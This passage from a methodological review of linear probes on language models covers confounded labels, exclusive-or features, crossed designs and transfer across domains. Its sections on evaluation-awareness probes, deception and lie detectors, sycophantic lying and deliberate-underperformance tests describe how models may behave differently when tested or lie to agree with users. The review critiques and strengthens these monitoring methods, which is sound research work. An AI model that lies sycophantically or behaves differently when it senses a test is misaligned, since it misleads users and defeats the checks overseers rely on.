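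Frozen probes can also mislead. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on stated bits and applied them unchanged to bits that the model had to infer. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the new activations contained the bit in a form that the frozen probes couldn't decode. A low score from a frozen probe can therefore mean that the model encodes the information differently in the new data, and a low score from a refitted probe can mean that the new training data favoured another label. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores.

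### Exclusive-or features

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the game, the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of the true bit and whether the speaker is a rival. If the speaker is always an ally, the prescribed answer equals the true bit, so holding one factor constant can create an aliased label.

Something similar can happen to a probe for true statements:

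| Statement | Negated? | True? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru. | no | yes | yes |
| Lima is in Kenya. | no | no | no |
| Lima is not in Peru. | yes | no | yes |
| Lima is not in Kenya. | yes | yes | no |

An affirmative statement is true when its city and country match, and a negated statement is true when they don't, so the match is the exclusive-or of truth and negation. A model has to compare the city with the country to judge any of these statements, so we would expect it to represent the match. If the training data contain no negated statements, a probe can learn the match instead of the truth.

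Write *t* = ±1 for truth and *n* = +1 for an ordinary statement or −1 for a negated one, so that the match is *tn*. Suppose the activations carry truth along one direction with a scale of 1 and the match along a perpendicular direction with a scale of *s*. Ordinary statements then have the activation (*t*, *st*). The smallest weights that give every one of them a margin of 1 are (1, *s*)/(1 + *s*²). For negated statements, whose activation is (*t*, −*st*), the margin becomes

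(1 − *s*²)/(1 + *s*²).

| Scale of the match (*s*) | Margin, ordinary | Margin, negated | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |

The probe is perfect on ordinary statements in all three cases. On negated statements, it works if truth has the larger scale, but it ranks false statements above true ones if the match has the larger scale.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) found a pattern like this in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Activations for true and false statements separate in a two-dimensional space, along one direction for ordinary statements and another for negated ones, so a classifier trained only on ordinary statements fails on negated ones. The calculation may also explain why Poulis and colleagues' probes ranked negated statements backwards in the early layers but did well in the middle layers. This would happen if the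 match had a larger scale than truth in the early layers and a smaller one in the middle layers, though they did not measure this.

This kind of failure is hard to anticipate because a constant feature doesn't correlate with the label in the training data. If a model also encodes exclusive-ors that have no obvious use, a change in any feature that never varied in training, even the topic, could weaken or reverse a probe. Probes often work on new topics, so if such exclusive-ors are common, they probably tend to have a smaller scale than the property itself.

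Training on both ordinary and negated statements removes the problem in this example. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the margins are *w*₁ + *sw*₂ for ordinary statements and *w*₁ − *sw*₂ for negated ones. Both must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are (1, 0) for any *s*. With real activations, a few negated statements may not be enough, because the probe can memorise them, as it can other counterexamples.

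The same reasoning supports Jayabahu's mixed probe. It could not have classified all the trials by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role, because no linear probe can compute the exclusive-or of two features from those features alone. A linear score adds a contribution from each feature. When the true bit is 1, the speaker is either an ally with a prescribed 1 or a rival with a prescribed 0. When it is 0, the speaker is either an ally with a prescribed 0 or a rival with a prescribed 1. Each pair of cases includes every feature value exactly once, so the two pairs have the same total score, and the probe cannot score both cases in one pair above both cases in the other.

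### Correct answers that the model doubts

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied a crossed design to probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, since such a probe might instead detect whether the model thinks its answer is correct. To separate the two possibilities, Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four language models and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Each model then judged one right and one wrong answer of its own, and Lu kept the pair only if both judgements were confident. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

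| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

A probe that reads correctness should rank B above C, and one that reads the model's judgement should rank C above B.

Lu first computed a direction from correctness labels alone, by taking the difference between the average activations of correct and wrong answers. Lu computed it on either mathematics questions or questions about film actors, then tested it on the other kind. In all eight combinations of model and test, the direction ranked wrong answers that the model believed (C) above right answers that it doubted (B) more often than not, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

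Next, Lu used all four cells to estimate a separate direction for each factor. If the letters stand for the average activation in each cell, then

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2
self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2.

Averaging the two differences, A − C and B − D, cancels any exclusive-or component. Suppose that component adds a vector v to A and D and subtracts it from B and C. It then contributes +2v to A − C and −2v to B − D. An experiment that used only accepted answers would have only A − C, so the exclusive-or component would remain.

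Even so, on held-out questions from the same subject, the correctness direction ranked B above C better than chance in only one of eight combinations of model and subject. The other seven AUROCs were between 0.219 and 0.483. The self-judgement direction ranked C above B in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915.

Correctness may still be decodable despite these results. The cells give an estimate of each factor's effect, but the two effects may point in similar directions. If *c* is the effect of correctness and *j* the effect of self-judgement, B's average score along *c* minus C's is proportional to *c*·*c* − *c*·*j*. Even with a perfect estimate of *c*, this difference is negative if the effects overlap and *j* is large enough. A classifier trained on all four cells could choose a direction that avoids *j*, but Lu only tested differences of averages. The study also selected confident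 judgements, so it doesn't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use.

### Evaluations that look like ordinary prompts

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, often called deployment. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from messages that people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed format with context and trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user messages, the top-left and bottom-right cells below, and the paired probe on all four cells. The percentages show how many prompts each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24:

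| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Standard: 98.8%. Paired: 98.5% | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions. Standard: 94.5%. Paired: 7.2% |
| Casual format | First turns of MuTual dialogues. Standard: 0.0%. Paired: 100.0% | ShareGPT messages. Standard: 0.0%. Paired: 0.0% |

The standard probe evidently classified prompts by their format. Prompt length probably doesn't explain its results, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of its two training sets. Tone doesn't seem to explain them either, because the probe still classified almost all of the user messages as deployment after they were rewritten in formal, academic language with the same structure.

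The 94.5 percent are errors only if a rewritten message still counts as deployment. A user's question with four options added looks much like a test, and a model that could recognise tests might reasonably classify it as one. The label is based on where the message came from, which the model has no access to. Rewriting can also add cues. In Devbunova's first version, some rewritten questions included answers supplied by the rewriting model, and the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of them as evaluations.

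The paired probe may have succeeded by distinguishing source datasets, because every deployment prompt in the four cells came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did. A probe that detected the subjects and phrasing of ShareGPT messages, and classified everything else as an evaluation, would get all four cells right. The MuTual results make this more plausible, because the paired probe classified all the MuTual prompts as evaluations even though they are the opening turns of conversations and contain little to suggest a test. Devbunova tested the probe on a random 20 percent of the same data, so a shortcut based on source would have worked equally well there. The 7.2 percent shows that the paired probe doesn't rely on format alone. Testing it on evaluations and user messages from new sources would help show what else it uses.

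### The same task with different wording

One way to remove the source as a clue is to put the same task in both contexts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one task framed once as a user's request and once as a test. The prompts in a pair have the same topic and similar style and length, so the paper considers the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the framing words still differ, and a probe could learn those particular words.

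Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on the prompt's framing. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside each. For each of the 36 pairs of an evaluation framing and an ordinary-use framing, Noël computed a direction as the difference between the average activations. Directions from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Rewording the framing would therefore change a direction much more than adding tasks would.

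A similarity of 0.37 is still far above what unrelated directions would have in so many dimensions, and Noël estimates that 27 percent of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings. This common part might represent being evaluated or some other feature that the six evaluation framings share.

The choice of framing can also reverse a study's conclusion. Some researchers have compared probe scores across model sizes to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size was positive for 21 of Noël's pairs of framings and negative for 15. For three pairs with the same evaluation framing but different deployment framings, it was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. A correlation based on four models is normally very unreliable, but the trend for each pair was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of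 the test items.

Noël also examined the test set, a standard one from earlier studies. Its 200 or so evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that used only which words each prompt contained could separate the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. A high probe score on this set is therefore weak evidence of evaluation awareness, even if the probe's training pairs were perfectly matched.

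A researcher can't vary the framing fully independently of the label, because the framing is what makes a prompt an evaluation. The best alternative is to use many framings and keep some out of the training data. Jayabahu did this with probes that detect whether a prompt contains an instruction to deceive. The probes were trained on four wordings and tested on a fifth, and the AUROC ranged from 0.404 to 1.000, depending on the wording and the layer.

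### Regressing out a confound

If the data contain a confound, a researcher may try to remove it from the activations instead of collecting new data. The usual method is to fit a regression that predicts the activations from the confounding features, subtract its predictions from the activations, and train a probe on the residuals.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used this method to test whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). Each kind was represented by 250 questions from its own benchmark. At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then regressed out the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the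 model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, and they concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one kind of reasoning. A regression on source predicts the average activation for each benchmark, so subtracting its predictions gives every benchmark, and therefore every kind of reasoning, an average of zero. A linear probe's average score for a group is its score at the group's average activation, so no choice of weights can give one kind of reasoning a higher average score than another. When the groups are the same size, the weights that minimise the logistic loss are exactly zero, and the probe does no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which subtracts slightly less than the full average, but the result is nearly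 the same. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model represented each kind of reasoning perfectly.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have removed genuine information, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length in future. They also point out that a probe for the source benchmark was 100 percent accurate, but because the labels were aliased, this probe had to match the probe for reasoning.

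Their other checks don't isolate format either. The probe was still nearly perfect when they kept only the two benchmarks with four options per question, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. They also report 33.3 percent accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. This is puzzling because only the abduction questions had two options, so such a classifier should get all of those right and half of the rest, or about 67 percent.

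Regression works better when the label and the confound are only partly correlated. Suppose the activations contain a property *t* = ±1 that has correlation *ρ* with a confound *n* = ±1, and both are balanced. Regressing out *n* removes *ρn* and leaves *t* − *ρn*, with variance 1 − *ρ*². If the two agree on 95 percent of examples, *ρ* is 0.9 and 19 percent of the property's variance remains. None remains if they always agree, and all of it remains in a balanced crossed design, where *ρ* is zero.

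### How to build a crossed design

The first step is to list other labels that would explain the probe's score and count how often each agrees with the intended one. Sometimes the model's behaviour is enough to calculate this. Many deception probes learn to distinguish prompts with an honest instruction from prompts with a deceptive one, although the property of interest is whether the answer is false. Let *d*₁ be the share of false answers under the honest instruction and *d*₂ the share under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

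*γ* = [(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂]/2.

In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent of the time under the deceptive one, so the label for the instruction agreed with the label for the answer's truth on 78.5 percent of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two labels always agreed and no amount of that data could have separated them.

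The agreement rate *γ* also determines how much data a test needs. To expect at least *m* conflicting examples, a researcher needs *m*/(1 − *γ*) examples. For 25 conflicts, the researcher needs 100 examples if the labels agree 75 percent of the time, 500 at 95 percent and 2,500 at 99 percent. When the labels conflict in fewer than 1 percent of examples, constructing conflicts is usually easier than finding them.

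All four cells should be made from the same material by the same process. Devbunova's design would be stronger if each user message appeared in all four, with and without a benchmark format and with and without signs of a test. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite every cell, so that the probe can't use the model's style to predict the label. All versions of a message should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe may be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

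For part of speech, the two factors could be the tag of "flour" and whether the next word is "the":

| | Followed by "the" | Followed by another word |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | With flour the sauce thickens. | The flour is old. |
| Verb | Bakers flour the board. | Bakers flour every board. |

With equal numbers in each cell, neither the word itself nor a following "the" predicts the tag. A real dataset would need many such words. The previous word could still be a clue, since "with" often comes before a noun. The design can rule out specific shortcuts, but it can't rule out every way of predicting the tag from neighbouring words, because context determines the part of speech.

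Before training a probe, it is worth checking whether a classifier that sees only the text can predict the label, as *Excess Separability* does and as Noël did for the evaluation test set. If it can, the words that help it most may reveal a clue that the design does not control for. For some properties, such as part of speech, the text must predict the label, so the check should use only features that are supposed to be irrelevant, such as length or source.

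The finished dataset allows two experiments. The first trains a probe only on the cells where the labels agree and tests it on the cells where they conflict, to show which label this training favours. The second trains a probe on all four cells, to show whether the intended property is decodable when the other label no longer helps. The two training sets should be the same size, which Jayabahu's were not. If sources or wordings are among the factors, some of them should appear only in the test set.

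Accuracy should be reported separately for each cell. A probe that follows the wrong label perfectly will be 95 percent accurate on data where the labels agree 95 percent of the time, and 50 percent accurate on a balanced crossed set. On the crossed set, it will be 100 percent accurate in the cells where the labels agree and 0 percent accurate where they conflict, but a reader who sees only the 50 percent average might conclude that the probe has learned nothing.

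## Moving a probe to new topics and datasets

A crossed design varies one suspected shortcut and keeps everything else the same. Moving to a new topic or dataset changes many things at once, including how common each label is and sometimes the annotation rules. This test is closer to how people would use a probe, because nobody can collect training data on every subject, but a drop in the score is harder to explain. If a probe fails on words with unusual tags, that suggests it relied on word identity, but a probe trained on Czech essays could fail on Estonian ones for many reasons.

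### New topics within one dataset

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, kept the dataset fixed and changed only the topic. They used 25,492 arguments on eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, and trained linear probes on eight language models. The probes predicted parts of speech, grammatical relations, the types of names, and stance (whether an argument is for, against or neutral). The training and test sets covered the same topics in one setup and different topics in the other.

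The score was F1, which combines the share of a label's examples that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are right. On a 0 to 100 scale, moving to new topics lowered the average score by 0.5 points for parts of speech, 1.2 for grammatical relations, 4.5 for names and 11.0 for stance. These differences are roughly what one would expect, since grammar varies little between topics, while a word that signals support for nuclear energy may be useless in an argument about guns.

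New vocabulary explains only part of the drop. In a comparison of five of the models, 49 percent of the test names were missing from the training set when the topics were new, compared with 35 percent when they were familiar. Probes did worse on missing names in both setups. But the average score on names that did occur in training was also about 3.5 points lower when the topics were new.

Averaged over the four tasks, the order of the eight models barely changed. ELECTRA and DeBERTa swapped third and fourth place, with only 0.1 points between them on new topics. The order for stance changed more. This table also includes three much larger models that Waldis and colleagues tested:

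| Model | Stance, familiar topics | Stance, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 60.8 | 44.4 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 45.8 |
| BERT | 56.9 | 43.0 |
| ALBERT | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| Pythia (12B) | 65.2 | 41.6 |
| Pythia (12B), trained without duplicate texts | 66.1 | 50.4 |

Among the original eight models, BART fell from first to third on new topics and ALBERT rose from fourth to first. The top three scored within 1.5 points of one another, so their exact order means little. Llama-2, which has about a thousand times as many parameters as ALBERT, led ALBERT by 12 points on familiar topics, but that lead disappeared on new ones.

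### New corpora and languages

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, made a much larger change. Their probes graded essays by language learners on the Common European Framework of Reference, a scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The 6,049 essays came from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained 345 probes, using five kinds of probe at every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which turn text into vectors.

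They first tested these probes on a random fifth of the essays. Then they tested on each of the nine corpora in turn, after training on the other eight. They measured agreement with the real grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises an error by the square of its distance from the real grade. They also trained a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

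| | Same corpora | Corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' average score fell by about 35 percent, though the paper reports 37.9 percent. The two averages may not cover the same probes, because the paper reports 2,295 probes in the second test, or 255 per corpus instead of 345.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of particular corpora, such as language and topic. This was possible because the grades differed between corpora. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora, 373 of the 488 are at B2 or above. A probe that recognised the corpus could therefore guess the grade fairly well on a random split. When tested on a new corpus, the probes lost about 70 percent of their advantage over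 the baseline.

However, the baseline, which had no access to the activations, also fell by a quarter. Part of the drop may come from how the essays were graded. One Portuguese corpus takes each essay's grade from the course the student attended, another corpus uses the rounded average of three raters, and a third converts a ranking by 37 judges into grades. If B1 means different things in different corpora, even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would score lower. Leaving out first one and then both Portuguese corpora during training could help narrow down the causes, because the probe would still see Portuguese in the first case but not in the second.

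The order of models also changed on new corpora. When scores were averaged over the five kinds of probe, each at its best layer, Qwen3-8B came first on corpora used in training (0.712) and the much smaller E5-Large came fourth (0.649). On corpora left out of training, E5-Large came first (0.481) and Qwen3-8B second (0.453). This new order may not be reliable either, because the best of the three Qwen models on the left-out corpora varied from layer to layer.

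### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Many researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a single linear probe that separates true from false statements on any subject. Some found that such probes transfer well and others found that they don't. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to explain both results by testing many kinds of truth on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They started with five:

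| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who believed a particular answer. The model lied if it abandoned its first answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest case, the user favoured the model's first answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not distinguish lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

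For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so a true statement counted as a lie and a false one counted as honest.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | New examples from the same domain | above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other kinds of truth | high (0.99 from definitional to empirical) |
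| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | New examples from each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

The probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred, with varying success, to some earlier tests of deception involving insider trading, role-playing and deliberate underperformance.

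The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 shows that it carried some information about the five kinds of truth, with the labels reversed because a true statement counts as a lie in its training data. If it had tracked only literal truth, it would have scored near 0 on ordinary statements. Similarly, probes trained on ordinary statements would have scored near 0 on the expectation-inverted data if they had tracked only literal truth. They actually scored 0.55, which means that they had mostly stopped separating true from false once the model was playing a dishonest person.

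The failure on sycophancy also depended on how the model had been trained. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four kinds of truth (all except ethical) detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 after chat training. Ying and colleagues infer that chat training moves the encoding of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. In two pairs of Qwen models, however, they saw this drop in detection only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

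### What joint training can show

Ying and colleagues take the success of the jointly trained probe as proof that domain-general truth directions exist, and that training on one domain fails to find them. But they tested this probe by cross-validation, so every domain in the test data was also in the training data. A probe can do well on such a test even if the domains have nothing in common.

Suppose the activations consist of three numbers, and *t* is +1 for true and −1 for false. Facts have the activation (*t*, 0, 0), and sycophantic answers have (0, *t*, 0). A probe trained on facts gives every sycophantic answer a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe trained on both can use the weights (1, 1, 0) and classify both perfectly. Transfer fails and joint training succeeds, as before, even though the two domains share no encoding. If a third domain has the activation (0, 0, *t*),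 the joint probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on that domain. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, which is plenty for separate encodings.

Holding one domain out of training is therefore a stronger test. A probe that has found a common direction should still work on the held-out domain, whereas one that only adds up the encodings of its training domains should fail if the new domain has its own separate encoding. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks. This is better evidence for a common direction. But Ying and colleagues also suggest that their own general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, since steering the model along a general direction did not make it more truthful.

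The expectation-inverted data give another reason for caution. Honest statements are false in that dataset but true in the data for the five kinds of truth. Honesty is therefore the exclusive-or of whether a statement is literally false and whether the prompt is ordinary, and no linear probe can compute that from those two features alone. The joint probe must use something else, perhaps a feature for whether a statement fits the request or separate features for separate domains, neither of which is a general direction for literal truth.

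Another experiment shows that the five kinds of truth are encoded partly separately. Ying and colleagues erased everything in the activations that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. Each new probe was still nearly perfect on the kind it was trained on but at chance on the erased kind. The new probes transferred well to some of the remaining kinds and failed on others, even though the original probes had transferred between all five.

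### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports cosines that were mostly below 0.5 between truth probes from different tasks, and concludes that models encode truth separately for each task. Yet the cosine predicted how well the probes transferred only moderately, with an R² of 0.35. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, and 1 is perfect.)

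Ordinary cosine counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. A probe can have large weights on such directions with almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by its variance:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

Here *a* and *b* are the weight vectors of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. For two uncorrelated features with variances *s*₁ and *s*₂, *a*ᵀΣ*b* is *s*₁*a*₁*b*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂*b*₂. Take *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3):

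| Variances | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 100 and 1 | −0.80 | 91/109 = 0.83 |
| 1 and 100 | −0.80 | −899/901 = −1.00 |

The two probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions, but they agree on most examples when the first feature varies much more than the second. For the activation (10, 1), their scores are 13 and 7, and for (−10, 1) they are −7 and −13. On data where the second feature varies more, the probes almost always disagree.

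Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the low effective dimension of their data, which they put below 100. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of at least 0.957, while the ordinary cosine had at most 0.553.

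They leave the reason for this close relationship to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The covariance between the two probes' scores is *a*ᵀΣ*b*, and the two terms under the square root are the variances of those scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of these probes is the test domain's own, which is nearly perfect there, so a probe with closely matching scores will also rank the examples well, which makes the 0.98 less surprising. The measure can't forecast transfer to an unlabeled domain, because fitting that domain's own probe requires labels.

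Two probes can agree on nearly every example when the cosine similarity between their directions is low or negative, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that a model encodes truth separately for each task.

### Three explanations for failed transfer

If a probe fails in a new domain, the first step is to train another probe there. If the new probe succeeds, as it did on Poulis and colleagues' longer lists of cities, the property is decodable there, and three main explanations for the failure remain:

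1. The probe relied on a shortcut that exists only in its training data.
2. The activations contain a general direction that works in both domains, but the training data did not single it out.
3. The two domains have no common encoding of the property.

A different experiment separates each pair:

| Explanations | Experiment | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or missed general direction | Test the probe in its own domain, on examples where the suspected shortcut conflicts with the label | Failure suggests a shortcut. Success suggests that the probe learned a form of the property specific to that domain. |
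| Missed general direction or no common encoding | Train on several domains and test on one left out | Success suggests a general direction. Repeated failure fits separate encodings. |
| Shortcut or no common encoding | Remove the link between shortcut and label in the training domain, then train again and retest in the new domain | Improvement suggests a shortcut. No improvement fits separate encodings. |

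These experiments can support a common encoding but can't rule one out, since a probe trained on better data, or a different kind of probe, might still find it. The explanations can also be true together, because a shortcut may be why training missed the general direction.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, came closest to the experiment that removes the shortcut. Ordinary probes for wrong answers can use surface clues such as the length of the answer. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers came equally often with each word, so nothing about the answer alone predicted the new label. They trained small neural-network probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two other question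 sets:

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

Probes trained with the balanced labels had a higher AUROC in five of the six transfers. On Gemma and Llama, they did so despite scoring lower on TriviaQA itself, which would be expected if the ordinary probes had relied on clues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens. The added word may prompt the model to judge the answer, which would make correctness easier to decode regardless of the labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this and propose training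 ordinary probes on activations from the added word.

Their claim that the balanced labels eliminate answer-only shortcuts is also too strong for a nonlinear probe. Suppose 70 percent of long answers are right and 70 percent of short answers are wrong. A probe could call the word appropriate when a long answer comes with "True" or a short one with "False", and inappropriate otherwise, and be right 70 percent of the time. This rule is an exclusive-or, which a small neural network can compute. Bhandari and colleagues raise this possibility in their limitations.

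Another experiment supports the idea that training can miss information that transfers. The researchers kept only the 64 directions along which Gemma's activations varied most and retrained the probe. It retained 85 percent of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95 percent on HaluEval, but only 56 percent on PopQA. With 16 directions, the transfer to PopQA was no longer statistically significant. Evidently, some of the useful information was in lower-variance directions, which ordinary training tends to neglect.

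Researchers disagree about which explanation applies to sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained probes on sycophancy prompts and tested them on plain true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth. Pandey argues that the two tasks share an encoding, and that Ying and colleagues' probes missed it because they fit task-specific features. But Pandey describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regressions on the activations too, so the argument doesn't explain why they did better.

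A simpler explanation is that the two probes were trained on different labels. Pandey's probe learned to detect whether the user's stated belief was wrong, using activations from before the model answered. This is nearly the same property as whether a statement is false, so the probe should transfer well. Ying and colleagues' probe learned to detect whether the model had abandoned its own earlier answer, which is a different property, so the two results are compatible.

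### Successful transfer and shared shortcuts

Success in a new domain is weak evidence if both domains contain the same shortcut. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But the lies followed a common template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise it. It proposes a stricter test that uses a different format for the lies.

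The same concern applies to some of Ying and colleagues' best results. A language model wrote the statements for four of their five kinds of truth and produced the false versions using the same methods, so the false statements may share some feature of wording. The ethical examples came from an older dataset in a different format, so transfer between them and the other kinds is more convincing.

Poulis and colleagues tested transfer between domains with even less in common. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, detected true statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly, but it also averaged 0.96 when each equation or statement followed a question about its correctness. Hardly any shortcut in the wording could work for both equations and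 cities, though a less obvious shortcut might, such as the probability the model assigns to the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) mentions this as a possible confound even for truth probes that generalise well.

### False negatives

A transfer test gives a false negative when a low score leads researchers to conclude wrongly that the activations don't encode a property. Changes in the test data can lower the score even when the model encodes the property as well as before.

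A probe may score lower on new data because the data contain less information about the property. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) demonstrates this with small transformers that combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. A probe predicted the total weight from the activations with an R² of 0.64, but only 0.40 on new data where random error within each study mattered more.

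Garg generated the data, so it was possible to calculate how well anyone could have predicted the total weight. The "floor" is the best R² from the reported size of each study's random error, without inferring the variation between studies. The "ceiling" is the best R² from everything the model receives. The share of the available improvement that the probe recovered is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

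| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the data had become less informative. The representation had not become worse, since the share recovered did not fall. For real text, researchers can only estimate the ceiling. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's surface baseline serves as a floor for their proficiency probes, but without a ceiling we can't tell how much of the drop came from essays that were harder to grade.

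The meaning of the labels may also change, as it probably did between the proficiency corpora. Bhandari and colleagues met a similar problem on PopQA, a dataset of questions about obscure subjects with ambiguous names. The models often replied with a clarifying question, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer. A probe that detected factual errors would score lower for not flagging these replies.

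A probe applied to a new domain may still rank examples correctly but need a different cut-off. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to the same kind of statements in a chat format. The probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, but the scores were offset. If every score rises by 3, a probe with its old cut-off may call every statement true. Its accuracy on a balanced test set would then be 50 percent, while its AUROC would not change. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy exposes this problem, and a few labelled examples from the new domain are often enough to correct the cut-off.

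## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

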